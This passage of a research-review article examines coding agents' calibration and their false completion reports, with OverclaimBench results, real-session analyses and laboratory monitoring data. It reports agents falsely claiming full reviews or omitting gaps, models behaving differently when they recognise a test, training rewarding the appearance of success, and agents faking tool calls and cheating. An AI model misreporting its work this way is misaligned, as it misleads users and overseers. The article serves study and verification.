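This matters because agents have improved quickly. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 80.3% rate is higher than any of the average estimates from the finished-patch reviews, so if newer models gave the same estimates, those estimates would look too low.

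Something like this may have happened to Anthropic's Opus models on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared the scores agents gave their own work, from 0 to 100, with the percentage of hidden tests they passed. Opus 4.8 passed 65.1% on average and overrated itself by about 20 points. Opus 5 passed 96.8% and usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. Both models' average self-scores were therefore in the mid-80s, even though Opus 5's pass rate was more than 30 points higher.

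But the researchers asked the two models in different ways. Opus 4.8 gave its score at the end of the task, based on its "sense of effort". Opus 5 answered a separate question afterwards, "How well did you do?" A reader commenting on *Your agents are not time aware*, an earlier account of the work, suggested that a follow-up question could imply the work was poor and so lower the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same follow-up question and still overrated itself. It passed 82.0% of the tests on average, but gave scores in the mid-90s to several runs that passed fewer than half.

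Opus 5's estimates were also far from reliable when it failed. Both models estimated their scores at about 70% for rebuilding the programming language PHP, but they scored 7% and 14.5%.

If success rates drive the change, overconfidence should return when a recent model faces much harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found this in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, where they gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra open conjectures in geometry. Its forecasts averaged a 61.7% chance of success, but it resolved only 10.3% of the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit. The forecasts were still moderately useful for ranking which conjectures it was more likely to resolve (AUROC 0.714), though that figure rests on about nine successes.

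*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that searched for answers to easier questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 100%, so its confidence gave little indication of which answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more and was closer to its accuracy.

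Higher success rates can't explain all of the improvement. On the multiple-choice questions used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were almost equally accurate, at 74.5% and 76.0%, but the ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.069. On BigCodeBench, more capable Claude models were better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. This also points to a real gain, because a higher success rate does not by itself raise AUROC. Neither result involves a long task.

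More reasoning doesn't seem to make agents better at predicting whether they will succeed. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their success on multi-step tasks no better than other models. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that more reasoning had almost no effect on agents' calibration error, but that giving them more information about the task reduced it.

A fair comparison of old and new models would use tasks on which they succeed equally often. The contract experiment comes closest, because every model could solve half the problems. All of them were still overconfident, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the newest in the test. More capable models tended to learn more from their failures, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. For long coding tasks, rising success rates explain the evidence so far better than improved self-knowledge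 does. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but asked them how long their work would take, not whether it would succeed.

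## When coding agents report work they did not do

When a coding agent overclaims, as with "I ran the full test suite" in the invented session, it misstates something already in its own record. This is a different error from forecasting a 75% chance of success and then failing, where the agent misjudged an outcome it could not yet know.

### How an agent writes its final report

When an agent has no more commands to run, it writes a closing message, which is the report the user reads. The model generates this message the same way it generates any other text. The software does not fill it in from the log, and normally nothing checks the message against the log before the user sees it.

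The log is also hard to summarize accurately because it shows only the commands the agent ran, not the ones it skipped. To report that it had not opened 12 of 40 files, the agent would have to compare the list of files in the folder with the files it opened, which may be thousands of lines apart in its context. In long sessions, the software may also replace earlier parts of the context with a summary. An agent can hand parts of the work to subagents, which are further model sessions that it starts, and it often sees only what they report back.

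Smyth and colleagues call a report an overclaim only if the agent's own records contradict it. An agent that says "This should work" about a fix is making a prediction, and if the fix fails, the agent was at worst overconfident. "The fix works" is a claim about the code, which can be false even after careful testing. "I ran all nine test files" is a claim about the agent's own actions, and it is an overclaim if the transcript shows it ran only one.

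Researchers define overclaims differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, checks their claims of completion against hidden tests. In one of its 13 confirmed overclaims, the agent OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests. Under the stricter definition, this report would be an overclaim only if OpenCode's own transcript contradicted it.

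### OverclaimBench

Earlier studies of false success reports had either obstructed the task, for example by breaking a tool or removing a file, or looked at tasks that an automatic check showed to have failed. Smyth and colleagues wanted to know what agents report about long tasks that they could have finished. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five such tasks, each with a folder of files to review:

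- turning a software team's backlog into a plan for its next round of work
- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs
- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing files that configure a company's servers
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release

The files for each task fit into every model's context, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

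Eight commercial models ran in their own companies' command-line tools, and four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

The test for having read a file is very lenient. A file counts as "touched" if a command run by the agent or one of its subagents output at least one line that appears in no other file. One such line from a keyword search is enough, however long the file is.

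Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted these incomplete runs by whether the agent had admitted the gap to the user, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed a complete review. It saw the agent's closing message, any report the agent had saved, and a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. The last two groups, which the researchers call misleading, made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

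The table shows the number of runs in each group, out of 100 per model (40 for Gemini). The last column shows the percentage of incomplete runs that were misleading.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed full review | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
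| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Each percentage is based on 40 to 82 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The models differ more in how their reports mislead. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete, whereas Fable 5 claimed a full review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in only one. Omissions are harder for users to notice because they contain no telltale phrase, such as "all files", that users could learn to distrust.

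A run could also touch every file without reading each one in full. Only 19.3% of all runs read every line that the researchers could trace to a single file. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of those lines, and these shallow reviews do not count as overclaims.

### What subagents change

Splitting a large review among subagents might make it more complete and its report more accurate. To test this, the researchers ran another 1,200 reviews with the three Claude and three GPT models, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the rest.

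In both model families, requiring subagents raised the share of review runs that touched every file, although the rise for GPT-5.6-terra was not significant. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. With subagents required, 83% to 100% of incomplete reviews, depending on the model, failed to disclose the gap.

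One reason may be that the main agent passes on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (a report on the model's safety and abilities), which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If a subagent's claim is false, the main agent's report is false too, but the evidence against it may be in the subagent's records, which the main agent never saw. Runs in which the main agent delegated work are therefore less clear cases of overclaiming than the others.

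However, claims relayed from subagents can't be the main cause. The GPT models misled users about as often when they had to do all the work themselves. Opus 5 appears to use subagents only when a user asks for them, yet in the original experiment it claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs.

### How many defects the agents missed

A false claim of completeness might do little harm if the agent had read everything that mattered. To check whether it had, the researchers planted one to four defects in each task and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to find each one. They confirmed that a model reported each defect when given only the relevant files, and did not report it after they removed it.

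| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, did not mention the gap | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 76.8% |

In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs where it touched every file. The misses were due to what the agent had read, not to the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted they had not reviewed everything missed defects most often, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. The figures pool five tasks of different difficulty, so some of the 1.8-fold difference may also come from the mix of tasks.

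The claim matters because it affects what the user concludes about the code. Suppose that half of all projects contain a certain serious defect, and that agents never report one that isn't there. If an agent has touched every file and does not mention the defect, the chance that it is present falls from 50% to about 24%. If the agent has falsely claimed a full review, the chance falls only to about 37%. If it has not seen the relevant lines, the chance is still 49.5%, so the clean report is almost no evidence that the defect is absent. The agent may give the user the same reassurance in all three cases.

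### Limits of the judge and the scenarios

The researchers computed the 67.9% figure for incomplete reviews from the transcripts, without the AI judge, but the split between admission, silence and false claims depends on the judge's classifications. The judge was an Anthropic model, as were three of the models it assessed, and some reports are hard to classify. "I focused on the payment modules" could pass as an admission or as an ordinary description of the work. People also find such cases hard. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the author first confirmed one message from Claude Code as an overclaim, then reversed the decision on rereading because the message opened by stating that the two functions were not implemented.

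Silence about scope is also less serious than a false statement, since an agent may have good reasons to search a folder selectively. But the prompts asked agents to describe their scope, so it is reasonable to count silence as misleading. A reader who disagrees can count only the explicit false claims, which appeared in 52.8% of incomplete runs and 35.9% of all runs.

The choice of tasks limits the results more than the judge does. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer. They also made the folders large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaims. They warn against applying the rates to all kinds of agent work. A developer should probably expect far fewer false claims from a review of two files than from a review of a hundred.

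### False reports in real sessions

The problem also appears in logs of ordinary work, not only in test folders. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The agent worked inside a code editor in about 60% of them and from the command line in the rest.

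GPT-5.4, a language model, searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the quoted conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600, the agent misreported the state of its own work. Only two problems were more common. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38.33% of episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%. An episode can have several problems, and in more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes the agent also broke an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not.

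In one session, a developer asked an agent to check again, item by item, whether task 211 was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documentation and the code and had run checks, and that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address, and the program failed because the database had no column for it. Tang and colleagues could not determine why the agent's report was wrong. The agent may have run checks that did not cover this step, which would make its conclusion careless but its account of its actions true, or it may have reported checks it never ran.

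The category is broader than overclaiming because it includes sincere reports that turned out to be wrong. It is also narrower in one way, because it includes an episode only if a developer noticed the problem and complained about it in the chat. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions, so it can't be used to work out how often agents misreport their work.

The share of complaints that were about misreporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting did not necessarily become more frequent, because total complaints per user message fell. For example, if complaints fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages while the share about misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, complaints about misreporting would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand. The rise in share was not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions alone.

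Most problems of any kind do no harm beyond wasting the developer's time and reducing their trust. But where the log shows how a problem was resolved, the agent corrected itself without a complaint from the developer in only 3% of cases, and a developer who believes a false report has no reason to complain.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

AI companies now check their own models for false reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which version 5.2 has since replaced, describes two ways of doing this.

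During reinforcement learning, an automatic classifier flagged training episodes in which the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. In a set of training environments used for several models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6. The rates for later models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%. Most of the improvement therefore came before version 5.1.

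The other is an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, in which one model probes another and a judge scores the result. It scored "false completion claims", which are claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 scored lower (better) than earlier models on this measure. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios the audit contains. The audit also scored failures to disclose careless work, and on that measure Mythos 5.1 was broadly similar to other recent models.

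In a third test, a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8, according to a consultancy's account of Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5 (Digital Applied, 2026).

By Anthropic's own measures, false completion claims have fallen, and steeply on the summary test. There is less evidence for OpenAI's models. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic, which confirms that the problem exists but does not show a trend.

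### Why the results differ so much

Fable 5 appears in three of these tests, with very different results.

| Test | What it counts | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training monitor | Clear contradictions, out of all training episodes | 0.20% |
| Code summaries | Dishonest summaries of a failed session | 4.6% |
| OverclaimBench | False claims of a full review, out of all runs | 39% |
| OverclaimBench | False claims of a full review, out of incomplete runs | 74% |

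The two figures need not conflict, because the tests have different denominators. An agent can falsely claim to have finished only if it has not finished, and OverclaimBench consists of tasks that agents usually leave unfinished. The training monitor covers every kind of training task. If one in 370 training episodes had a clear gap, and Fable 5 made a false claim in 74% of those, the monitor would flag 0.20% of all episodes. The one-in-370 proportion is hypothetical, since nobody has published the real one.

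The evidence is also easier to find in some tests than in others. In the summary test, the failing tests are in the text that the model has to summarise. In OverclaimBench, the agent has to notice which files it never opened, and no error message lists them. A model could learn to report every visible failure honestly and still falsely claim a full review. The training monitor may also miss such cases because it flags only clear contradictions, whereas the judge in OverclaimBench receives a computed list of untouched files.

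Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. Anthropic reported these figures, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. OverclaimBench uses ordinary tools and neutral prompts to make recognition less likely, but can't rule it out.

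For a developer, the most useful result is the one from the task most like their own. The low rates from Anthropic offer some reassurance about a short task with visible test results, but OverclaimBench is a better guide for a long review that the agent could cut short without saying so.

### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a full review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that an agent loses track of what it has done. An agent's context may hold hundreds of commands, and it has no list of the files it skipped, so it could overlook a few. But then most false claims should come from nearly complete reviews, because an agent can notice that it has skipped nine-tenths of a folder without keeping careful records.

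Another possibility is that the model imitates the reports in its training text. People who write up a review have normally carried it out, so their lists of findings often come with a statement that the review was complete. The model could add the same statement whatever its own log contains. This would explain why the claim has so little to do with how much the agent read. It would not explain why Grok mostly fails to mention the gap while Fable 5 mostly denies it, unless later training or the companies' different tools shape how each model writes.

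Smyth and colleagues favour the explanation that training rewards the appearance of success. A grader that sees only the final report, or checks the work superficially, may score a confident account of a full review above an honest account of a partial one. Reinforcement learning would then discourage models from disclosing unfinished work, much as binary grading discourages them from answering "I don't know". On easy tasks, models tend to do the work they claim to have done, but on long or tedious tasks the work takes much more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little.

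The most direct support comes from OpenAI, which said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The rate might have been even higher without the training. But learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one.

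Anthropic found that at the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 referred to a grader in most long agentic coding episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention one. Anthropic does not think the model was gaming the grader in most of these episodes. But the episodes do show that the model often considers how its work will be judged, which must be true for the reward explanation to hold.

A variant of this explanation doesn't require a faulty grader. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, training could not have taught it the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. The difference would appear only on harder tasks in real use. This can't be quite right for Claude, because Anthropic's monitor did find false reports during training. The important question is whether the graders rewarded them. Anthropic has published a similar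 figure for cheating, which earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes in a large group of coding environments. The same figure for false reports would be among the most useful a laboratory could publish.

Experiments could separate the explanations. Just before the agent writes its report, the software could give it a list of the files it has not opened. If false claims then disappeared, agents had been losing track of which files they had read. If the claims continued, the cause would be how the model writes reports. Researchers could also ask the agent, in a separate copy of the same session, which files it had read. An agent that answered correctly there but claimed a full review in its report would have had the information and not used it.

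Researchers could test whether false reports come from imitating training text or from reward by giving the same transcript of an unfinished review to versions of one model saved at different stages of training, and asking each to write the final report. If the base model claimed a full review as often as the finished assistant, imitation would be enough to explain the false claims. If the claims became more common during reinforcement learning, and less common when graders could see the transcript and rewarded disclosure, reward would be the more likely cause. Only a company with access to a frontier model's training process could test the effect of that change in grading on the model.

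## How to decide what to check when confidence is unreliable

A developer who can't tell which of an agent's claims are false can still decide sensibly what to check. The decision also depends on what an error would cost and how long a check takes. Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is wrong, $L$ the cost of missing the error, and $c$ the cost of a check. If a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when

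$$p \cdot L > c$$

Dividing by $L$ gives a break-even point: the developer should check any claim whose chance of being wrong is above $c/L$.

### The rule applied to the coding session

In the invented session, the agent made 20 claims, four of them false. Suppose each check takes 5 minutes and each missed error takes either 60 or 30 minutes to repair later. The table shows the total minutes spent on checks and repairs.

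| What the developer checks | Missed error costs 60 | Missed error costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 | 120 |
| All 20 claims | 100 | 100 |
| Ten flagged claims, including three of the four false ones | 110 | 80 |
| Only the four false claims | 20 | 20 |

The last row requires perfect discrimination, which no real signal offers. The row above it is more realistic and matches the version of the session in which the agent stated 70% confidence in ten claims and 90% in the other ten, for an AUROC of 0.66.

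That signal saves time only when a missed error would waste between about 17 and 50 minutes. Three of the ten flagged claims are false (30%), and so is one of the ten unflagged claims (10%). A check takes 5 minutes, so if a missed error would waste 30 minutes, checking is worthwhile only for claims with more than a 16.7% chance of being false (5/30), and the developer can skip the unflagged ones. If it would waste 60 minutes, the threshold falls to 8.3%, and the unflagged claims are worth checking too. Below the 17-to-50-minute range, it is faster to check nothing, and above it, to check everything.

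Without discrimination, every claim has the same chance of being wrong. If every claim also takes the same time to check and wastes the same time if wrong, the only sensible choices are to check all of them or none. Calibration still affects that choice. If the tool reports 80% confidence and is well calibrated, the 20% chance of error is well above the 8.3% threshold, so the developer checks everything and loses 100 minutes. If the tool is overconfident and reports 95%, a developer who believes it assumes a 5% chance of error, checks nothing and loses 240 minutes.

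*Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automated checks. One experiment awarded 100 points for a correct program, deducted 10 for each attempt and 1 to 5 for quick checks, and varied the deduction for a final verification. When that deduction was small, always verifying was the best policy or nearly tied for best. When it was large, selective policies did better, such as using a test with a smaller deduction to decide whether to run the final verification.

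Real checks also miss errors. If a check finds an error with probability $d$, it is worthwhile only when $p \cdot d \cdot L > c$. The programmers tested by Kaufman and Murali recognised about half of the incorrect assertions. If the developer's five-minute checks were no better, checking all 20 claims would take 100 minutes, and the two missed errors would add another 120. The total of 220 minutes is only slightly less than the 240 for checking nothing, so the quality of the checks can matter as much as their number.

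### Sorting claims by the harm of an error

Developers usually know more about the consequences of an error than about its probability. In the next table, every claim has a 20% chance of being wrong. The times are invented and given in minutes.

| Claim | Cost of a missed error | Cost of a check | Expected loss if unchecked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain function builds the report | 5 | 2 | 1 | Skip |
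| The library option exists | 10 | 1 | 2 | Check |
| The server reads its configuration only at start-up | 120 | 10 | 24 | Check |
| All tests pass | 240 | 1 | 48 | Check first |

The false claims about the server and the tests are more harmful than the invented library option because no error message would expose them. The developer can sort claims this way without a confidence score, and can refine the sorting with known error rates for each kind of claim, since models invent package names far more often on some tasks than on others.

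The weakness is that the developer has to estimate the harm an error would do, and may underestimate it. A wrong function name is harmless in a conversation but not in a command that deletes files. It makes sense to estimate the harm again before relying on a claim for an action that is hard to undo.

### Tests the agent did not write

Running an existing test suite takes almost no attention, and the result does not depend on how confident the agent sounds. In the coding session, running all nine test files would reveal the two failures and show that the report was false.

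Test results also seem to separate good programs from bad ones better than the model's own probabilities. *Bayesian control for coding agents* combined feedback from several checks into one probability that a program was correct. On average, this was better than token probabilities at ranking correct programs above faulty ones. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues had three small coding models write programs and retry when verification failed. The share of correct programs rose by 6 to 26 percentage points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench, with the weakest models gaining most.

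The tests should come from someone other than the agent, because an agent that misunderstands a task is likely to build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Even independent tests can check too little. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that converts numbers to base 7 and wrongly adds a zero to every result. Deleting the zero made the program pass all the tests, but it still failed in one special case that they did not cover. A project's tests also leave many claims unchecked, such as the one about the server's configuration file.

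### Reports that link claims to evidence

An evidence-linked report attaches a command result or a file line to each claim. "All tests pass" would come with the command and its output, so the developer would see that only one test file ran. If these links cut the average check from five minutes to one, checking all 20 claims would take 20 minutes instead of 100. If a missed error wastes 60 minutes, checking a claim would save time on average when its chance of being wrong is above 1.7%, down from 8.3% without the links.

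In the Stack Overflow survey of developers, 93% of 13,945 respondents said it was at least somewhat important that AI tools cite their sources, and 52% said it was very important. The survey does not show how often they open the links.

Smyth and colleagues mention "claim-to-evidence ledgers", which check each claim against the actions or evidence behind it. If the agent writes the link from a claim to its evidence, the link can be wrong or lead to a line that doesn't support the claim, so it is safer for the software to copy the command and its output directly from the transcript. Links also don't show what the agent left out, so the report needs a computed list of files the agent did not open and tests it did not run. OverclaimBench's list of untouched files shows that software can compute this.

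The agent also must not be able to tamper with the log, because a report that links to a log is only as reliable as the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an extreme case investigated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

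### A second reviewer

A second model can look for faults while the developer does something else, but its agreement is weak evidence. Kaddour and colleagues compared forecasts that three models made, before any work began, about whether a task would succeed. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those unanimous forecasts were correct. When prompted to find bugs in finished patches, the models all agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

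The researchers also tried taking the lower of two estimates, one from before the work and one from a review of the patch. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates were far too high, so almost any method that lowered them would have helped.

A reviewer needs the original request to judge a change well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan and İçöz (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge 492 pieces of AI-generated code, and both did worse without a description of the problem. These models are old, but the finding should still hold because code can look fine and do the wrong thing.

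Human reviewers seem to need similar help. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed code labelled as a language model's work, although people had written all of it. They looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough review. Seeing the prompt that had supposedly produced the code helped them compare it with its purpose. The study recommends specific instructions for reviewing AI-written code, because telling people to be "extra careful" is not enough.

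### Sampled audits

The rule requires a value for $p$. The developer can estimate it by thoroughly checking a random sample of claims and counting the errors.

Only a fairly large sample can justify checking nothing. If the true error rate were 8.3%, the break-even point in the first example, a sample of 20 claims would still contain no errors about 18% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only when the sample reaches 35 claims. Checking 35 claims at five minutes each would take almost three hours, which is too long for one session but reasonable for a team whose agents make hundreds of similar claims.

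The sample has to be random, because sources such as logs of developers' complaints include only the errors that users happened to notice. The result applies only to the kind of claim sampled, and the team has to repeat the audit when it changes models or starts a different kind of work.

An audit estimates how many errors remain among the unsampled claims but does not find them. To catch errors during a run, it helps to choose the right moment to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment with an agent built on MiniMax-M2.7, in which verification meant generating several possible next actions and scoring them. When every step was verified, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the usual cost. When only the closeout steps were verified, the 4% of steps in which the agent wraps up its work, it solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the usual cost. Verifying at regular intervals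 did not bring the same benefit. The 0.6-point difference means little, but verifying all the other steps added cost without visibly improving the results.

### Smaller tasks

Splitting a job into smaller tasks gives the developer more of these points to check the work. It may also make the agent's work more complete. Smyth and colleagues found that agents read the smallest share of the material in the two review tasks with the most text. A developer who needs a review of 40 files could ask for eight reviews of five files each, then take a few seconds to compare each list of five with the log.

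Having the main agent hand the work to subagents is not as good as splitting it by hand, because when gaps remained in OverclaimBench, the final reports usually didn't mention them. But splitting the work by hand takes the developer time and can hide faults that are visible only when the parts are compared. In the OpenLibrary example, if the two lists of fields had been reviewed separately, both reviews might have found nothing wrong.

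### Showing doubt in the code editor

A code editor could highlight the words or lines most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each corrected three faulty Python programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, spending up to ten minutes on each.

Each programmer worked on three programs, one with no highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with likely edits highlighted. To find the likely edits, the researchers had first asked six other programmers to correct each program, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text.

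| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |

In a study of 30 programmers, highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit. The programmers were significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when low-probability tokens were. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed were not significant, which is unsurprising with so few people.

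In the base-7 program, highlights based on the model's token probabilities marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return" because a programmer could have written something else there. The likely-edit highlights marked only the unwanted zero. But the likely-edit highlights came from people who had already corrected that exact program, so the experiment shows how useful good highlights could be without measuring how useful an ordinary editor's would be.

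In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) used a probe on a small model to predict which lines of a new program a repair would change. GPT-4o wrote the programs, and stronger models repaired the ones that failed their tests, changing as little as possible. The probe's Brier skill was about 0.2, well above Rathnasuriya and Yang's best result for whole programs (0.041), though predicting edited lines is a different task.

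The probe works on code from much larger models because it reads the finished text, so a user would not need access to a commercial model's internals. Gros and Devanbu did not test whether programmers work better with these estimates.

Highlights may help more when they come with alternatives. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor that highlights a token only if another choice would significantly change what the program does. A second model judges this, partly because the coding model is often confident in a poor choice. Clicking a highlight shows the alternatives and explains how they differ. For a password function, for example, the editor offered a stronger way to scramble stored passwords.

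In one study, 18 people, most of them students, used HiLDe for two security-related tasks and an ordinary assistant for two others. Their code contained 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe, an average of 2.67 compared with 3.89. They considered each suggestion for about 76 seconds before accepting it with HiLDe, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant. They also took about two minutes longer per task, although this difference was not quite significant. Avoiding a security hole is worth two extra minutes, but the tasks were chosen to provoke insecure code, and there would be fewer errors to catch in routine work.

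HiLDe's users rated their confidence in their finished work at 4.4 out of 5, almost the same as with the ordinary assistant (4.5). But many of them chose an alternative that only partly closed a file-access hole, and none of them found the complete fix. One participant using the ordinary assistant did find it, after consulting outside documentation. The ordinary assistant could show up to five versions of the code, and several participants took a pattern that appeared in all of them as a sign that it was correct. This check fails when the model repeats its errors across versions.

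### Letting agents act on their own doubt

An agent could also reconsider a step when its confidence is low. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence and a reason for it with every action. If confidence fell below a threshold, usually 80% or higher, the agent used that reason to reconsider, produced three alternatives and chose the one with the best combination of confidence and agreement. The agents completed more tasks, and the expected calibration error of their final-step confidence fell from 0.306 to 0.174 on household tasks and from 0.335 to 0.188 on shopping tasks. None of the tasks involved coding.

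In coding, studies conflict on whether retrying uncertain work helps. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 retry steps with high uncertainty. Success on software tasks rose by up to 15.6 points, and runs took 1.2 to 3.0 times as long. But when Lalwani and colleagues had small models rewrite programs they were uncertain about, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points in 11 of 12 setups.

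This could be because the agents used much larger models and could learn from the results of their commands, whereas the small models rewrote a program with no new information. The 15.6-point figure is also the best case, and extra attempts alone can raise success. Retrying the same number of randomly chosen steps would show how much the uncertainty signal contributed.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation of why such corrections can fail. The researchers took 1,864 recorded runs by agents built on two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks were household chores, online shopping and AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They replayed each run up to each of its steps except the last, inserted a correction at that point and let the agent finish. They tried four kinds of correction: self-reflection,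 feedback from a critic, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

In AppWorld, a combination of 14 uncertainty signals identified failing runs fairly well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the signals gave little indication of which step to correct in a failed run, because a step's uncertainty was nearly unrelated to how much a correction there would help. Even for the best signal, P(True), the median rank correlation for advice based on past failures was only 0.15. P(True) was also one of the worst signals for identifying failing runs, so a developer could not choose a signal for one purpose by testing it on the other.

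Corrections can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. If $g$ is the average gain from correcting a failing run and $h$ the average harm to a successful one, a correction is worthwhile only when

$$p \cdot g > (1-p) \cdot h + c$$

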